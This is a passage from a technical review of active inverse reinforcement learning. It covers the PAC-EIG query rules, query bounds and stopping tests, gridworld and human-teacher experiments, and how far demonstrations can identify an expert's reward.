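where R*(s) is the apprentice's immediate regret in state s and ν(s) is its expected discounted number of visits. Bajgar and colleagues therefore also propose a weighted rule. In the published version, they multiply the information from each state by ν(s). In a later revision, they multiply the immediate regret by ν(s) before assigning the labels, and call the result νPAC-EIG. Either version directs queries to the part of the world where the apprentice will spend its time, which matters most when the world is large and the task always starts in the same few places.

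The guarantee does not automatically hold for νPAC-EIG, because the revision keeps the same thresholds. Suppose the apprentice visits each of 100 states equally often, so that ν(s) = 0.1 when γ = 0.9, and has an immediate regret of 0.09 in each. The weighted regret is then 0.009 in every state, below the threshold of 0.01, so every label is at worst "approximately correct". But the total regret is 0.9, nine times the tolerance of 0.1. A threshold of ε/|S|, where |S| is the number of states, would prevent this.

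### From a large regret to a single bad choice

In the proof for the unweighted rule, the apprentice takes the action most likely to be optimal in every state. The proof shows that if this apprentice does not yet meet the PAC condition, some query must be informative.

Lemma 1 says that a policy with a large regret must make at least one bad choice. The regret from a state s is the immediate regret there plus the discounted regret from wherever the agent goes next:

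V*(s) − V^π(s) = R*(s) + γE[V*(s') − V^π(s')].

Let Δ be the largest immediate regret in any state and M the largest total regret from any state. The equation implies M ≤ Δ + γM, so M ≤ Δ/(1 − γ). A policy with a regret of ε must therefore have an immediate regret of at least (1 − γ)ε in some state, which gives the threshold for the labels.

The learner does not know the true reward, so Lemma 2 extends the argument to probabilities. Suppose the posterior probability of a regret of ε or more is above δ. Under each reward that produces this regret, the apprentice makes a bad choice in at least one state. The probabilities of a bad choice in each state must therefore add up to more than δ, so at least one state has a probability of δ/|S| or more. With 100 states and δ = 0.1, that is one in a thousand. This is the worst case, in which the risk is spread evenly across the states. If a single state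 accounts for all the risk, its probability is at least δ, which is a hundred times higher.

### From a possible bad choice to information

Theorem 1 shows that asking the expert about this state must give the learner a minimum amount of information. Write |A| for the number of actions. If the apprentice's choice is bad, one of the |A| − 1 other actions is the best, so at least one of them, a', has a conditional probability of 1/(|A| − 1) or more of being the best. The label for a' is therefore "not approximately correct" with a probability of at least

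δ / (|S|(|A| − 1)).

But the apprentice chose the action most likely to be optimal, and at least one of the |A| actions must be optimal, so its choice is optimal with probability at least 1/|A|. The label for a' is "correct" with at least that probability. The learner therefore assigns non-negligible probability to both labels, and they predict different behaviour.

If the label is "correct", the expert is at least as likely to take the apprentice's action as a'. If it is "not approximately correct", the expert is at least exp(β(1 − γ)ε) times as likely to take a'. Since a' is then the best action with probability at least 1/(|A| − 1), and a Boltzmann-rational expert takes the best action with probability at least 1/|A|, the probability of a' exceeds that of the apprentice's action by at least

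g = (1 − exp(−β(1 − γ)ε)) / (|A|(|A| − 1)).

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probabilities they give to any event. Here the distance is at least g/2, because a' leads by g under one label and has no lead under the other.

Pinsker's inequality turns this distance into information. It says that the KL divergence between two distributions is at least twice the square of their total variation distance. The information from a query is the average KL divergence between the prediction given the label and the learner's overall prediction. The overall prediction cannot be close to both of the predictions above, since they are at least g/2 apart, and the two divergences must add up to at least g²/4. Multiplying by the smaller of the two label probabilities gives

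EIG_min = δ(1 − exp(−β(1 − γ)ε))² / (4|A|²(|A| − 1)³|S|).

This is in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms, and 1 nat is 1.44 bits.

The published proof has 8|A|³|S| in the denominator, which gives a larger minimum, but it relies on the event that a' is the best action. With three or more actions, the labels do not determine that event, because several actions may be much better than the apprentice's choice. An answer could therefore be informative about which action is best without being equally informative about the labels. The revised proof uses a single label throughout, which makes the minimum smaller.

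Having the apprentice take the action most likely to be optimal is convenient for the proof but can be reckless. In the opening example, this apprentice would take action 1 or action 2, with a 50% chance of losing 150 points, although action 0 has the higher expected return. The proof does not cover an apprentice that takes action 0, which is never optimal. Bajgar and colleagues note that the proof can be adapted to any policy with a high enough chance of taking a low-regret action in every state. They expect that the policy with the lowest expected regret usually meets this condition. When it doesn't, they suggest shifting some probability onto the action most likely to be optimal. In the example, once the expert has answered, the apprentice that minimizes expected regret would choose the same action as the one that takes the action most likely to be optimal.

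### From information to a number of queries

The learner cannot keep gaining information forever, because its initial uncertainty about the labels is finite. In each state, the apprentice may choose any of |A| actions, and there are |A| − 1 alternatives to compare with each. The labels for all possible apprentices therefore number |S||A|(|A| − 1). An unknown with three possible values has an entropy of at most ln 3, so the total entropy is at most

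h_max = ln 3 × |S||A|(|A| − 1).

As long as the PAC condition fails, PAC-EIG finds a query that reduces this entropy by at least EIG_min on average. Theorem 2 concludes that the expected number of queries is at most h_max/EIG_min. Written out, this is Corollary 1:

expected queries ≤ 4 ln 3 × |A|³(|A| − 1)⁴|S|² / (δ(1 − exp(−β(1 − γ)ε))²).

The bound applies to the expected number of queries because a surprising answer can increase the learner's uncertainty. An unlucky learner may therefore need more queries than the bound, but by Markov's inequality, the chance of needing more than ten times as many is at most 10%.

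Little of the argument is specific to PAC-EIG. A learner that picks states at random picks the informative state with probability 1/|S|, so the same reasoning gives it a bound |S| times larger. Reward-EIG would also work if the prior contained only finitely many rewards, because the reward determines the labels, so an answer is at least as informative about the reward as about the labels. The bound would then contain the entropy of the reward in place of the entropy of the labels. With a continuous prior, the entropy of the labels is still finite, but the entropy of the reward is infinite because identifying a real number exactly takes infinitely many yes-or-no questions.

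For Bajgar and colleagues, the important consequence is the qualitative one that the learner keeps making progress as long as the apprentice is not good enough. Unlike the action-entropy rule, it can't query the jail forever, because a query there gives no information about any label.

### How large is the bound?

For a gridworld with 100 states, 5 actions, γ = 0.9, β = 4 and ε = δ = 0.1, the initial entropy is at most 2,197 nats and the guaranteed information is 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ nats per query, so the bound is about 9 × 10¹² queries. In the experiments, the weighted rule met this standard in gridworlds of this kind within about 50 queries. The table shows how changing one setting at a time affects the bound.

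| Setting | Bound on expected queries |
|---|---|
| 100 states, 5 actions, γ = 0.9, β = 4, ε = δ = 0.1 | 9.1 × 10¹² |
| ε = 0.05 | 3.6 × 10¹³ |
| ε = 10 | 1.5 × 10¹⁰ |
| δ = 0.01 | 9.1 × 10¹³ |
| γ = 0.99 | 8.8 × 10¹⁴ |
| 36 states | 1.2 × 10¹² |
| 2 actions | 2.3 × 10⁹ |

The constants in the published version give 2.3 × 10¹¹ for the first row, which is no more useful for planning. Bajgar and colleagues do not claim the bound is tight.

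The two-action example, with a gap of 1 point and β = 2, shows where the slack comes from. There is only one step, so 1 − γ becomes 1. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 940 queries. But the learner can stop once the expert has chosen one action two more times than the other, which takes 2.5 queries on average, because it is then 98% sure which action is better.

Part of the difference comes from the entropy. The bound allows for 2.2 nats, but the learner is only uncertain about which of two actions is better, which amounts to 0.69 nats. A larger part comes from the information per query. The theorem guarantees 0.0023 nats, but when the learner is 95% sure and about to stop, a query provides 0.070 nats, 30 times as much. With both figures corrected, the same argument gives a bound of 10 queries. The remaining factor of four arises because early queries are more informative than late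 ones and the learner can stop before its uncertainty reaches zero.

When β(1 − γ)ε is small, the bound grows as 1/ε², because 1 − exp(−β(1 − γ)ε) is approximately β(1 − γ)ε. This is steeper than the inverse dependence on ε that the paper describes. In the table, halving the tolerance from 0.1 to 0.05 roughly quadruples the bound.

This part of the bound reflects the real difficulty of learning from a noisy expert which of two nearly equal actions is better. With the settings in the first row, the threshold for a bad choice is 0.01 points. When two actions differ by that much, an expert with β = 4 prefers the better one only 51% of the time. A learner that does not know which is better needs about 2,200 answers in that one state to become 90% sure. Halving the gap between the actions quadruples this number too.

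The other factors in the bound are probably due more to how it is proved. The bound contains |S|² because the proof assumes that the learner is uncertain about every state and that each state contributes a small part of the risk. Bajgar and colleagues suggest counting only the states that the agent can reach within 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is 10 steps for γ = 0.9. That would need a separate proof, because 35% of the total discounted weight lies beyond the tenth step. They also expect the number of actions to matter less in practice, since the learner soon rules out most apprentice policies and only has to check the one that remains.

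### Does the number of queries have to grow as 1/δ?

In the two-action example, reducing δ from 0.05 to 0.001 raises the bound from 940 to 47,000. The learner needs a lead of four choices instead of two, and its average number of queries rises only from 2.5 to 5.2. Each extra choice in the lead multiplies the odds by e², so the required lead grows with the logarithm of 1/δ.

Growth is also usually logarithmic in active hypothesis testing, where a decision-maker chooses noisy tests to find out which of several hypotheses is true. The usual aim is to minimise the expected number of tests plus L times the probability of a wrong conclusion, where L is the penalty for an error. According to *Sequentiality and Adaptivity Gains in Active Hypothesis Testing* (2012), the minimum of this sum grows as log L, even if the decision-maker must fix all the tests in advance. Raising L plays the same role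 as lowering δ.

*Active sequential hypothesis testing* (Naghshvar and Javidi, 2012) analyses a policy with two phases. The policy begins with tests that distinguish every pair of hypotheses. Once one hypothesis is probable enough, it switches to the tests that best distinguish that hypothesis from the others. A similar analysis might give a better bound for PAC-EIG, since Theorem 2 treats every query as if it were the least informative one. The extension would not be trivial, because the paper's results concern a finite list of hypotheses with known test probabilities, whereas each PAC-EIG label covers many rewards.

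In some problems, growth of order 1/δ is unavoidable. *Fixed Confidence Best Arm Identification in the Bayesian Setting* (Jang, Komiyama and Yamazaki, 2024) studies a learner that tests several options, such as designs for a website, and has to name the best one. The options' true values come from a known Gaussian prior, and the learner's probability of error, averaged over that prior, must be at most δ. The probability that the best two options differ by less than some small amount is proportional to that amount, so the learner can guess only when the gap is of order δ or smaller. Telling apart two options that differ by δ takes on the order of 1/δ² samples, and gaps of about this size occur with a probability of order δ. They therefore contribute on the order of δ × 1/δ² = 1/δ samples to the average.

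This reasoning assumes that the learner must find the very best option. An (ε, δ)-PAC apprentice may choose either of two nearly equal actions, so for a fixed ε it does not have to tell apart actions with ever smaller gaps as δ shrinks. The 1/δ factor in Theorem 2 is therefore more likely a weakness of the proof than a feature of the problem.

### What the probability refers to

Jang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of guarantee. A frequentist guarantee limits the chance of failure to δ for every possible true state of the world, while a Bayesian guarantee limits it to δ on average over the prior. PAC-EIG's condition, which is based on the learner's own posterior, implies the Bayesian guarantee. If the posterior probability of failure is at most δ whenever the learner stops, the overall failure rate is also at most δ, provided that the prior and the expert model are right.

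Suppose the learner in the two-action example starts with a 90% belief that action 2 is better and stops when its probability of error is at most 5%. If the expert's first choice is action 2, the learner stops at once. To conclude that action 1 is better, it has to see action 1 chosen three more times than action 2. The learner reaches the wrong conclusion 0.2% of the time when action 2 is better and 13.5% of the time when action 1 is better. If the prior is right, the average failure rate is 1.5%, well below δ, but if the two cases are equally common, it is 6.9% and the guarantee fails.

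The assumed β matters in the same way. A learner that starts from equal odds, assumes β = 2 and waits for a lead of two choices is 98% sure of its conclusion. If the expert's true β is 0.5, the conclusion is right only 73% of the time.

A frequentist guarantee is not always preferable. Jang and colleagues prove that any algorithm that identifies the best option with a frequentist guarantee needs infinitely many samples on average over their prior, because it must distinguish even options that are almost equally good. A tolerance such as ε removes this problem by letting the learner accept either of two such options.

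A recent paper, *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, uses tools from *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* to give a frequentist guarantee. The learner has no prior, but it assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, with a known limit on the size of the weights. With probability at least 1 − δ over the expert's demonstrations, the apprentice's loss shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. This loss includes a bonus for randomness, as in the earlier work. The guarantee depends on δ only through a logarithm.

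However, this result applies only after a warm-up period whose length depends on the unknown reward. The learner cannot compute this length, so the experiments use a third of the demonstrations as the warm-up. PAC-EIG's condition is more practical because the learner can check it at any time from its own posterior. Both guarantees assume that the learner knows how noisy the expert is.

### Guarantees from whole trajectories

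The theorems concern queries for single actions. Bajgar and colleagues extend them to trajectories by arguing that a trajectory is at least as informative as a query about any one state along it. This certainly holds for the starting state, and that is enough for the theorem if the learner may start a demonstration in any state.

Theorem 1 guarantees a minimum information gain from a direct question about a state, but not from a demonstration that may not reach that state. In the gridworlds, where one move in ten is random, a slip in any particular direction happens once in 50 moves. If a critical cell can be reached only by such a slip at one point on the normal route, about 49 demonstrations in 50 will never enter it. A learner that can only watch the task from its usual start may therefore gain far less information per demonstration than the theorem guarantees for a direct question about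 the cell.

### Knowing when to stop

Theorem 2 is far too loose for planning the number of queries, so in practice the learner has to test the PAC condition after each answer. The learner computes the apprentice's regret under each posterior sample and counts how many exceed ε. In the experiments, Bajgar and colleagues drew between 200 and 1,000 samples at each step and kept every other one, leaving 100 to 500.

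Such a small sample can make an apprentice look safer than it is. Suppose the true posterior probability of excessive regret is 15% and δ = 0.1. With 100 independent samples, there is about a 10% chance that no more than 10 show excessive regret and the apprentice passes the test. The learner repeats the test after every query, so it has many chances to stop too early.

*Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Trinh, Chen and Brown, 2022) uses the same stopping condition for robots, with a finite-sample correction like the one in Brown and Niekum's certificate. The robot stops asking for demonstrations when the true percentile of the regret is within the tolerance with 95% confidence. For δ = 0.1 and 100 independent samples, at most 4 may have regret above the tolerance, compared with 10 without the correction. With 500 samples, the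 corrected limit is 38 instead of 50.

Trinh and colleagues also divide the regret by the difference in return between the optimal policy and a random one, so a user can state the tolerance as a percentage without knowing the scale of the rewards. In 5-by-5 gridworlds with four features, the corrected limit on regret came close to zero after five or six demonstrations and was above the true regret in almost every case.

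## How do the query rules compare in experiments?

Bajgar and colleagues compared the rules in three types of gridworld, with 16 random instances of each. The agent has five actions, one move in ten is random, and γ = 0.9. The learner starts without any demonstrations and asks 150 queries. In the 6-by-6 world with a jail, the learner has to learn only the rewards for mud, water and lava. In the other two types, every cell has its own unknown reward, drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 3.

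| Gridworld | Unknown rewards | Expert's β | Expert's answer to a query |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 by 6, with a jail | 3 | 4 | A whole trajectory |
| 10 by 10, task starts in one of two cells | 100 | 4 | One action |
| 8 by 8, task starts in any cell | 64 | 2 | One action, or a trajectory of up to five steps |

After each answer, the experimenters measured the entropy of the reward posterior, the apprentice's true regret and the posterior distribution of that regret.

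### Results in the gridworlds

In the jail world, the learner that used action entropy never got past the jail. With either information-gain rule, the learner found an optimal policy within 10 queries in all 16 runs. With only 16 runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as 17% at the 95% confidence level. This world is also fairly easy because it has only three unknown numbers.

The rules differ more clearly in the 10-by-10 world. By query 50, νPAC-EIG, the version of PAC-EIG that weights each state by how often the apprentice visits it, had brought the true regret to zero, and the apprentice met the PAC standard for ε = δ = 0.1. Fifty single-action queries can cover at most half of the 100 cells, so the learner had worked out which cells it could ignore. The theoretical bound, which applies only to the unweighted rule, is about 9 × 10¹² queries.

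Reward-EIG and ActiveVaR left the apprentice with more regret than νPAC-EIG, and unweighted PAC-EIG did about as well as those two. The advantage in this world therefore comes from the weighting, not from asking about regret instead of the reward. An apprentice that starts in one of two cells never enters large parts of the board, so a learner without the weights can spend many queries on cells that do not matter. A weighted version of ActiveVaR might do as well as νPAC-EIG, but Bajgar and colleagues did not test one.

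In the 8-by-8 world, the task can start anywhere, so every cell matters at least a little. Both information-gain rules led to lower regret and lower reward entropy than policy entropy, action entropy and random queries, but ActiveVaR roughly matched them. Reward-EIG and the regret-based rule did about equally well on both measures. Learning the reward and training the apprentice required different queries only when much of the world was irrelevant to the task. Action entropy improved little after about 50 queries, because the learner kept asking about cells where several actions were almost equally good.

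The experiments included ActiveVaR only in the single-action tests. When the expert answered with trajectories, the new rules were compared with action entropy and random queries, so their advantage over the best older rule is unknown there.

The entropy results for the 10-by-10 world are also less reliable than the regret results. The usual estimation method works poorly with 100 unknown rewards, so the experimenters fitted a Gaussian to the posterior samples and reported its entropy. A Gaussian has the highest entropy of any distribution with the same covariances, so this estimate tends to be too high if the posterior isn't Gaussian, and it could hide differences between the rules.

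### Computing time

Nearly all the computing time went into inference, because the learner reran its sampler from scratch after every answer. Inference took about 5 seconds in the jail world and about 5 minutes in the 10-by-10 world. Scoring took negligible time under every rule, so speed is no reason to prefer one rule to another.

At 5 minutes per query, a person who answers 50 queries waits more than four hours. The wait is longer in larger worlds because each unknown reward adds a dimension for the sampler to explore. The sampler also needs a value for every state and action, but the images a car's camera might record are too numerous to list.

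Bajgar and colleagues later tried to remove this obstacle with QVIRL, which fits a distribution over Q-values instead of drawing samples. They first tested it in random 8-by-8 gridworlds. The learner began with one short demonstration and used Reward-EIG to request up to 30 more, each at most five steps long. QVIRL's results were close to those of ValueWalk, the sampler they used as a reference.

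AVRIL, the older variational method, did much worse and stopped improving after 10 queries. Bajgar and colleagues suggest that its uncertainty estimates do not change enough after new answers. All three methods used the same query rule, so even a good rule can fail if the posterior is poor. Because AVRIL does not estimate uncertainty about Q-values, the experimenters had to draw rewards from its posterior and solve a planning problem for each one, which is practical only in small worlds with known dynamics.

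The second test used the lunar lander simulation, which has continuous states. The learner received one full demonstration and then chose among 100 possible starting states, and the expert answered with a 10-step segment. Averaged over 10 runs, both Reward-EIG and ActiveVaR did substantially better than random queries. The test had no sampler for comparison, so it does not show how much better the queries could have been.

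The 100 candidate states came from recordings of the expert. A learner limited to such states can rarely ask about dangerous situations that experts usually avoid. The test also required a simulator that can place the lander in any chosen mid-flight state.

Bajgar and colleagues did not combine QVIRL with PAC-EIG, so the evidence for PAC-EIG and its weighted version comes entirely from gridworlds with at most 100 cells. Even in small worlds, one QVIRL training run took between 2 and 15 minutes on a single processor core, so retraining from scratch after each of 30 answers would take between 1 and 7.5 hours. QVIRL's advantage is that it can handle problems too large for the sampler.

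### Critiques and comparisons from simulated teachers

Cui and Niekum compared their critique method, ARC, with policy entropy and random queries in 100 random 8-by-8 gridworlds. Each ARC query was an eight-step trajectory for a simulated teacher to critique. The policy-entropy learner received the optimal action in eight states of its choice. After four queries, ARC's policies were clearly better than those from random trajectories but clearly worse than those from policy entropy. After twelve queries, ARC's policies were nearly as good as those from policy entropy, and they were better in the gridworlds with the fewest features.

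ARC had a more general advantage when Cui and Niekum counted the teacher's effort. They assumed that marking the end of a segment takes as much effort as demonstrating one action, and a typical eight-step trajectory needed only two marks. The result depends on this assumption, but a person has to watch the whole trajectory before marking it. If each mark took four times as long as demonstrating an action, two marks would take as long as demonstrating eight actions.

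Critiques also help when several actions are equally good. In a simulated task where a robot arm places an object on a table, the policy-entropy learner became less certain about the reward after seven queries because one version of the task had tied optimal actions. A demonstration shows only one of the tied actions, but a teacher who critiques trajectories can approve of several.

A larger problem can also change the ranking of the rules. In *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), a simulated person chose between pairs of outcomes until the learner predicted 90% of the choices correctly. The learner needed 958 queries when they were chosen at random, 563 when chosen by information gain, and 413 when chosen by a rule called Boundary Lookahead. Information gain's advantage over random selection shrank as the number of outcome features grew, and with the most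 features it needed more queries. The gridworld results may therefore not carry over to rewards with many more unknowns.

### Tests with people

All these experiments used a simulated expert or teacher. In the gridworlds and the lunar lander, it followed the Boltzmann formula with the same β that the learner assumed. In the random gridworlds, the true rewards also came from the learner's prior. The results therefore show which rules work well when the learner's model is correct. An information-gain rule depends on that model both to interpret past answers and to predict the next one.

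People are less consistent than simulated teachers. In a study from *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people rated trajectories in two simulated control tasks and often gave different ratings to trajectories with similar returns. Policies based on their ratings were still only slightly worse than policies based on simulated ratings.

The available studies with people test the query rules only indirectly, because none combines Bayesian IRL with demonstrations from starting states that the learner chose. In the closest study, Trinh and colleagues asked 11 people to teach a robot in a gridworld and a driving simulation. The participants chose the states themselves, and the robot stopped them once it was confident that its regret was at most 30% of a random policy's. On average, 14% of their actions in the gridworld and 8% in the driving task were suboptimal,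 even though some participants had designed the reward.

The robot stopped after demonstrations in 22% of the states in the gridworld and 25% in the driving task. This was over 60% fewer states than when a simulated expert demonstrated optimal actions in random states. Trinh and colleagues suggest that people pick informative examples. In a separate simulation, they let the robot choose the states by a rule like ActiveVaR, which needed only about 13% fewer states than random choice.

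These figures suggest that a thoughtful teacher could choose better examples than the query rule, but they do not prove it because the human and simulated tests used different rewards. The figures also show that random queries are a weak baseline, so a rule that beats them may still be worse than letting the person decide what to show.

In *Give Me an Example Like This*, Hou, Hindriks and colleagues (2024) directly compared letting the teacher choose what to demonstrate with letting the learner choose, and the results favoured the learner's choices. Eighteen people used a joystick to steer an agent to a goal, and each taught under three conditions. In the first, they chose the starting positions themselves. In the second, the learner chose the starting positions where it was most uncertain. In the third, the learner handed over control for a few steps at a time when it needed help. Each participant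 gave 60 full demonstrations, or an equal number of steps, in each condition.

| Teaching method | Training steps until the agent succeeded reliably | Mental demand | Time the person spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner chose the starting positions | 54,000 | 4.6 | 1 (reference) |
| Person chose the starting positions | 93,000 | 9.1 | 2.2 times as long |
| Learner asked for help a few steps at a time | 69,000 | 8.3 | 3.6 times as long |

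When people chose the starting positions themselves, half tried to spread them evenly, and only four looked for critical positions. They often chose positions where the learner didn't need help.

The difference in training steps is hard to interpret because the agents also used different training algorithms. The results for time and mental demand are more convincing and favour whole trajectories over isolated steps. This matters for PAC-EIG because its theorems and best experimental result both concern single actions. The agent in this study already knew the reward and used the demonstrations only to train faster, so the study does not show whether the same choices would help a learner infer a reward.

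The order of the queries can matter too. Questions that jump between unrelated situations are tiring and may lead to mistakes, but the rules in the gridworld tests don't account for how different a query is from the previous one. In *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations* (Hou, Hindriks and colleagues, 2025), a robot asked for demonstrations from positions close to the goal first, then from gradually harder ones. In a study with 26 people, this took less of their time and led to fewer failed demonstrations than another active method. The participants also taught better afterwards without the robot's guidance, including in new situations. This robot also knew the reward.

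Studies of comparison queries involve an unknown reward. The learner in *Asking Smarter Questions* starts with demonstrations, then uses information gain to choose pairs of trajectories for a person to compare. If the person neglected a feature when demonstrating, such as the robot's distance from people, the usual posterior can put high probability on the wrong weight for that feature, and the learner wastes its first questions on correcting the error. The paper's method replaces this posterior with a new prior that keeps what the demonstrations revealed about the features the person handled well, makes all weights for a neglected feature equally likely, and keeps the weights for irrelevant features near zero.

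In simulation, the new prior improved on the standard method by up to 30.8% when there were few questions, even though both methods used information gain to choose them. In the study with people, the new prior also improved the inferred reward, and improved it further when the robot explained what it was unsure about.

*CRED* (2026) describes a method that designs the environment for each comparison as well as choosing the trajectories. Participants answered six questions per task and found this method's questions easier to evaluate and less mentally demanding than those of the alternatives.

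## Can the expert's reward be identified, and does choosing the environment help?

The gridworld tests measured the apprentice's regret in the environment where the expert acted. An apprentice can reach zero regret there with a reward quite unlike the expert's, because many rewards lead to the same behaviour. The difference between the rewards may matter once the environment changes, and more demonstrations in the original environment cannot remove it.

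Some of this ambiguity is harmless. The best policy stays the same if every reward is multiplied by the same positive number. It also stays the same if the same amount is added to every step of a task that never ends, since every return changes equally. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) call this ambiguity "representational" and compare it to the choice between dollars and cents. They put the reward of zero everywhere, which fits any behaviour of a perfect expert, in the same category.

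A Boltzmann-rational expert with a known β removes some of this ambiguity, because the frequency of its mistakes reveals the scale of the rewards and rules out the zero reward.

### Potential shaping

A less obvious change to the reward also leaves behaviour the same. Give each state s an arbitrary number Φ(s), called its potential, and add

γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s'. This is potential shaping. Along a trajectory, the γΦ(s') from each step cancels the discounted −Φ(s') from the next, so only −Φ(s₀) from the starting state remains. Every return from s₀ changes by this amount, whatever the agent does on the way.

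Suppose a door connects two rooms, A and B, and γ = 0.9. At each step the agent can stay or use the door. Staying earns 1 in room A and 2 in room B, and using the door earns nothing. Setting Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 10 changes the reward for using the door from room A to 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, and the other rewards change in the same way.

| State and action | Original reward | Original Q-value | Shaped reward | Shaped Q-value |
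|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room A, stay | 1 | 17.2 | 1 | 17.2 |
| Room A, use the door | 0 | 18 | 9 | 18 |
| Room B, stay | 2 | 20 | 1 | 10 |
| Room B, use the door | 0 | 16.2 | −10 | 6.2 |

Both Q-values in room B fall by 10 and those in room A stay the same, so the gaps between the actions are still 0.8 and 3.8. With β = 2, a Boltzmann-rational expert in room A uses the door with probability 0.83 under either reward. But the two rewards describe different motives. An expert with the original reward likes being in room B, while one with the shaped reward finds the rooms equally pleasant but loves entering room B and hates leaving it.

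By the same reasoning, a Boltzmann-rational expert's demonstrations can identify the reward only up to potential shaping. The expert's choices in a state depend only on the gaps between the Q-values there, so unlimited demonstrations determine those Q-values up to a constant for each state. Subtracting an arbitrary Φ(s) from every Q-value in state s and applying the inverse Bellman equation gives the true reward plus the shaping term γE[Φ(s')] − Φ(s). In a gridworld with 36 cells and 5 actions, a separate reward for each action in each cell gives 180 unknowns. The expert's behaviour determines 144 Q-value gaps, which leaves one unknown per cell.

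### What different experts reveal

In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) work out exactly what remains ambiguous about the reward under each of the usual expert models. They let the reward depend on the next state as well as the current state and action, so it can also be redistributed over next states. For example, if an action leads to one cell with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, adding 1 to the reward for the likelier outcome and subtracting 9 from the other leaves the expected reward the same. The reward for an outcome that never occurs can take any value.

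They prove that the behaviour of a Boltzmann-rational expert with a known β determines the reward up to shaping and redistribution. The same is true of an entropy-regularised expert, which values randomness in its own actions. Shaping and redistribution never change which of two policies has the higher return, so the learner can correctly rank all policies in that environment, including bad ones.

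An optimal expert reveals much less about its reward. Even if it shows every optimal action in every state, the learner finds out which policies are best but usually cannot rank the others. It can always rank them only if the environment has a single state and two actions. If the expert shows only one of several optimal actions, the learner cannot even tell which other policies are optimal. All these results assume that the learner knows how the expert's behaviour depends on its reward. If the expert is irrational in an unknown way, its reward is even more ambiguous.

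An apprentice that stays in the expert's environment can therefore meet the PAC condition without identifying the true reward. Its regret depends on gaps between Q-values, which shaping and redistribution do not affect. PAC-EIG's labels depend on the same gaps, so it never uses a query to resolve this ambiguity.

An apprentice that moves to another environment may need to know more about the reward. Suppose the learner has inferred the shaped reward for each action in the two rooms, and the apprentice then works in a building where the door is locked, so trying it leaves the apprentice in room A. Under the original reward, staying earns 1 per step and trying the door earns nothing. Under the learner's reward, trying the door earns 9 per step, so the apprentice keeps trying the locked door forever and loses 10 points compared with staying.

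The learner has assigned the action a reward that the shaping formula gives only for reaching room B. If it kept a separate reward for each outcome, shaping would preserve the optimal policy under any dynamics. But the expert never remained in room A after trying the door, so its behaviour does not constrain the reward for that outcome.

A change in the discount rate can cause a similar failure. With γ = 0.4, the Q-values under the original reward are 1.67 for staying in room A and 1.33 for using the door. Under the shaped reward, using the door still has the higher Q-value, 9.67 compared with 4.87 for staying, because the added terms cancel only at the old discount rate.

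Skalse and Abate prove that such failures can be as bad as possible. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies the same way. If the new dynamics differ from the old in even one state, two rewards that fit the expert equally well can be a distance of 1 apart in the new environment. The same holds for almost any change in the discount rate.

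Even a tiny change in the dynamics can do this. In the redistribution example, suppose we add k to the reward for the likelier outcome and subtract 9k from the other. If the probabilities shift from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.89 and 0.11, the expected reward changes by −0.1k. This change can outweigh everything else because k can be as large as we like.

This is a worst case over all possible rewards, and a Bayesian learner's prior can exclude most of them. In the gridworld where only the mud's reward was unknown, shaping would also change the rewards of ordinary cells, which the learner already knew, so the prior rules out the shaped rewards. With a broader prior, some ambiguity remains, because demonstrations never change the relative probability of two rewards that predict the same behaviour. The learner can detect this problem by testing the PAC condition in the new environment. If the condition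 fails, the learner needs information that the old environment may not provide.

### Watching the expert in several environments

Observing the expert in the locked building is also a good way to get that information. Both actions in room A lead to the same place there, so the gap between their Q-values equals the difference between their immediate rewards. A Boltzmann-rational expert with β = 2 stays with probability 0.88, so the learner can infer that the reward for staying is 1 higher than the reward for trying the door.

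In the open building, using the door from room A was better by 0.8 overall. Its immediate reward is 1 lower, so being in room B at the next step must be worth 1.8 more, or 1.8/0.9 = 2 before discounting. Together with the gap of 3.8 in room B, this determines all four rewards up to a common constant, which neither building alone could have done.

The result holds more generally. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, and Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that observing entropy-regularised experts with the same reward in two sufficiently different environments can determine the reward up to a constant. Each environment alone leaves one free number per state, but the reward must be the same in both, which gives more equations than free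 numbers when there are enough actions. Both results assume that the learner knows the expert's exact policy, so they do not address how many demonstrations to collect or where to collect them.

Observing the expert in several environments can help even more when the expert is perfect, because a single environment reveals little about the reward. Amin and Singh give the example of a psychologist who wants to understand a mouse's motives and can rearrange the maze. If the reward depends only on the state and the learner can choose any dynamics, the learner can recover the reward up to scale and an additive constant with a number of experiments that grows only logarithmically. If the learner must choose from a fixed list of environments, picking the most informative one each time is close to optimal.

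*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) splits the reward into a lasting part that the expert brings to every task, such as a driver's courtesy to pedestrians, and a known reward for the task at hand, such as parallel parking. If the learner can set the task reward, it can find the lasting part by binary search. It builds an environment in which the expert can either stay in a state or leave for a reference state with zero reward. The expert stays if the lasting and task rewards add up to more than zero.

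Suppose a state's lasting reward is 0.3, and the learner knows only that it lies between −1 and 1. With no task reward, the expert stays, so the lasting reward is at least 0. With a task reward of −0.5, the expert leaves, so the lasting reward is at most 0.5. With a task reward of −0.25, the expert stays, so the lasting reward is between 0.25 and 0.5. Each task halves the range, so after seven tasks its midpoint is within 0.008 of the true value. The learner can run this search in every state at once, so seven demonstrations are enough for any number of states if each one shows what the expert does in every state.

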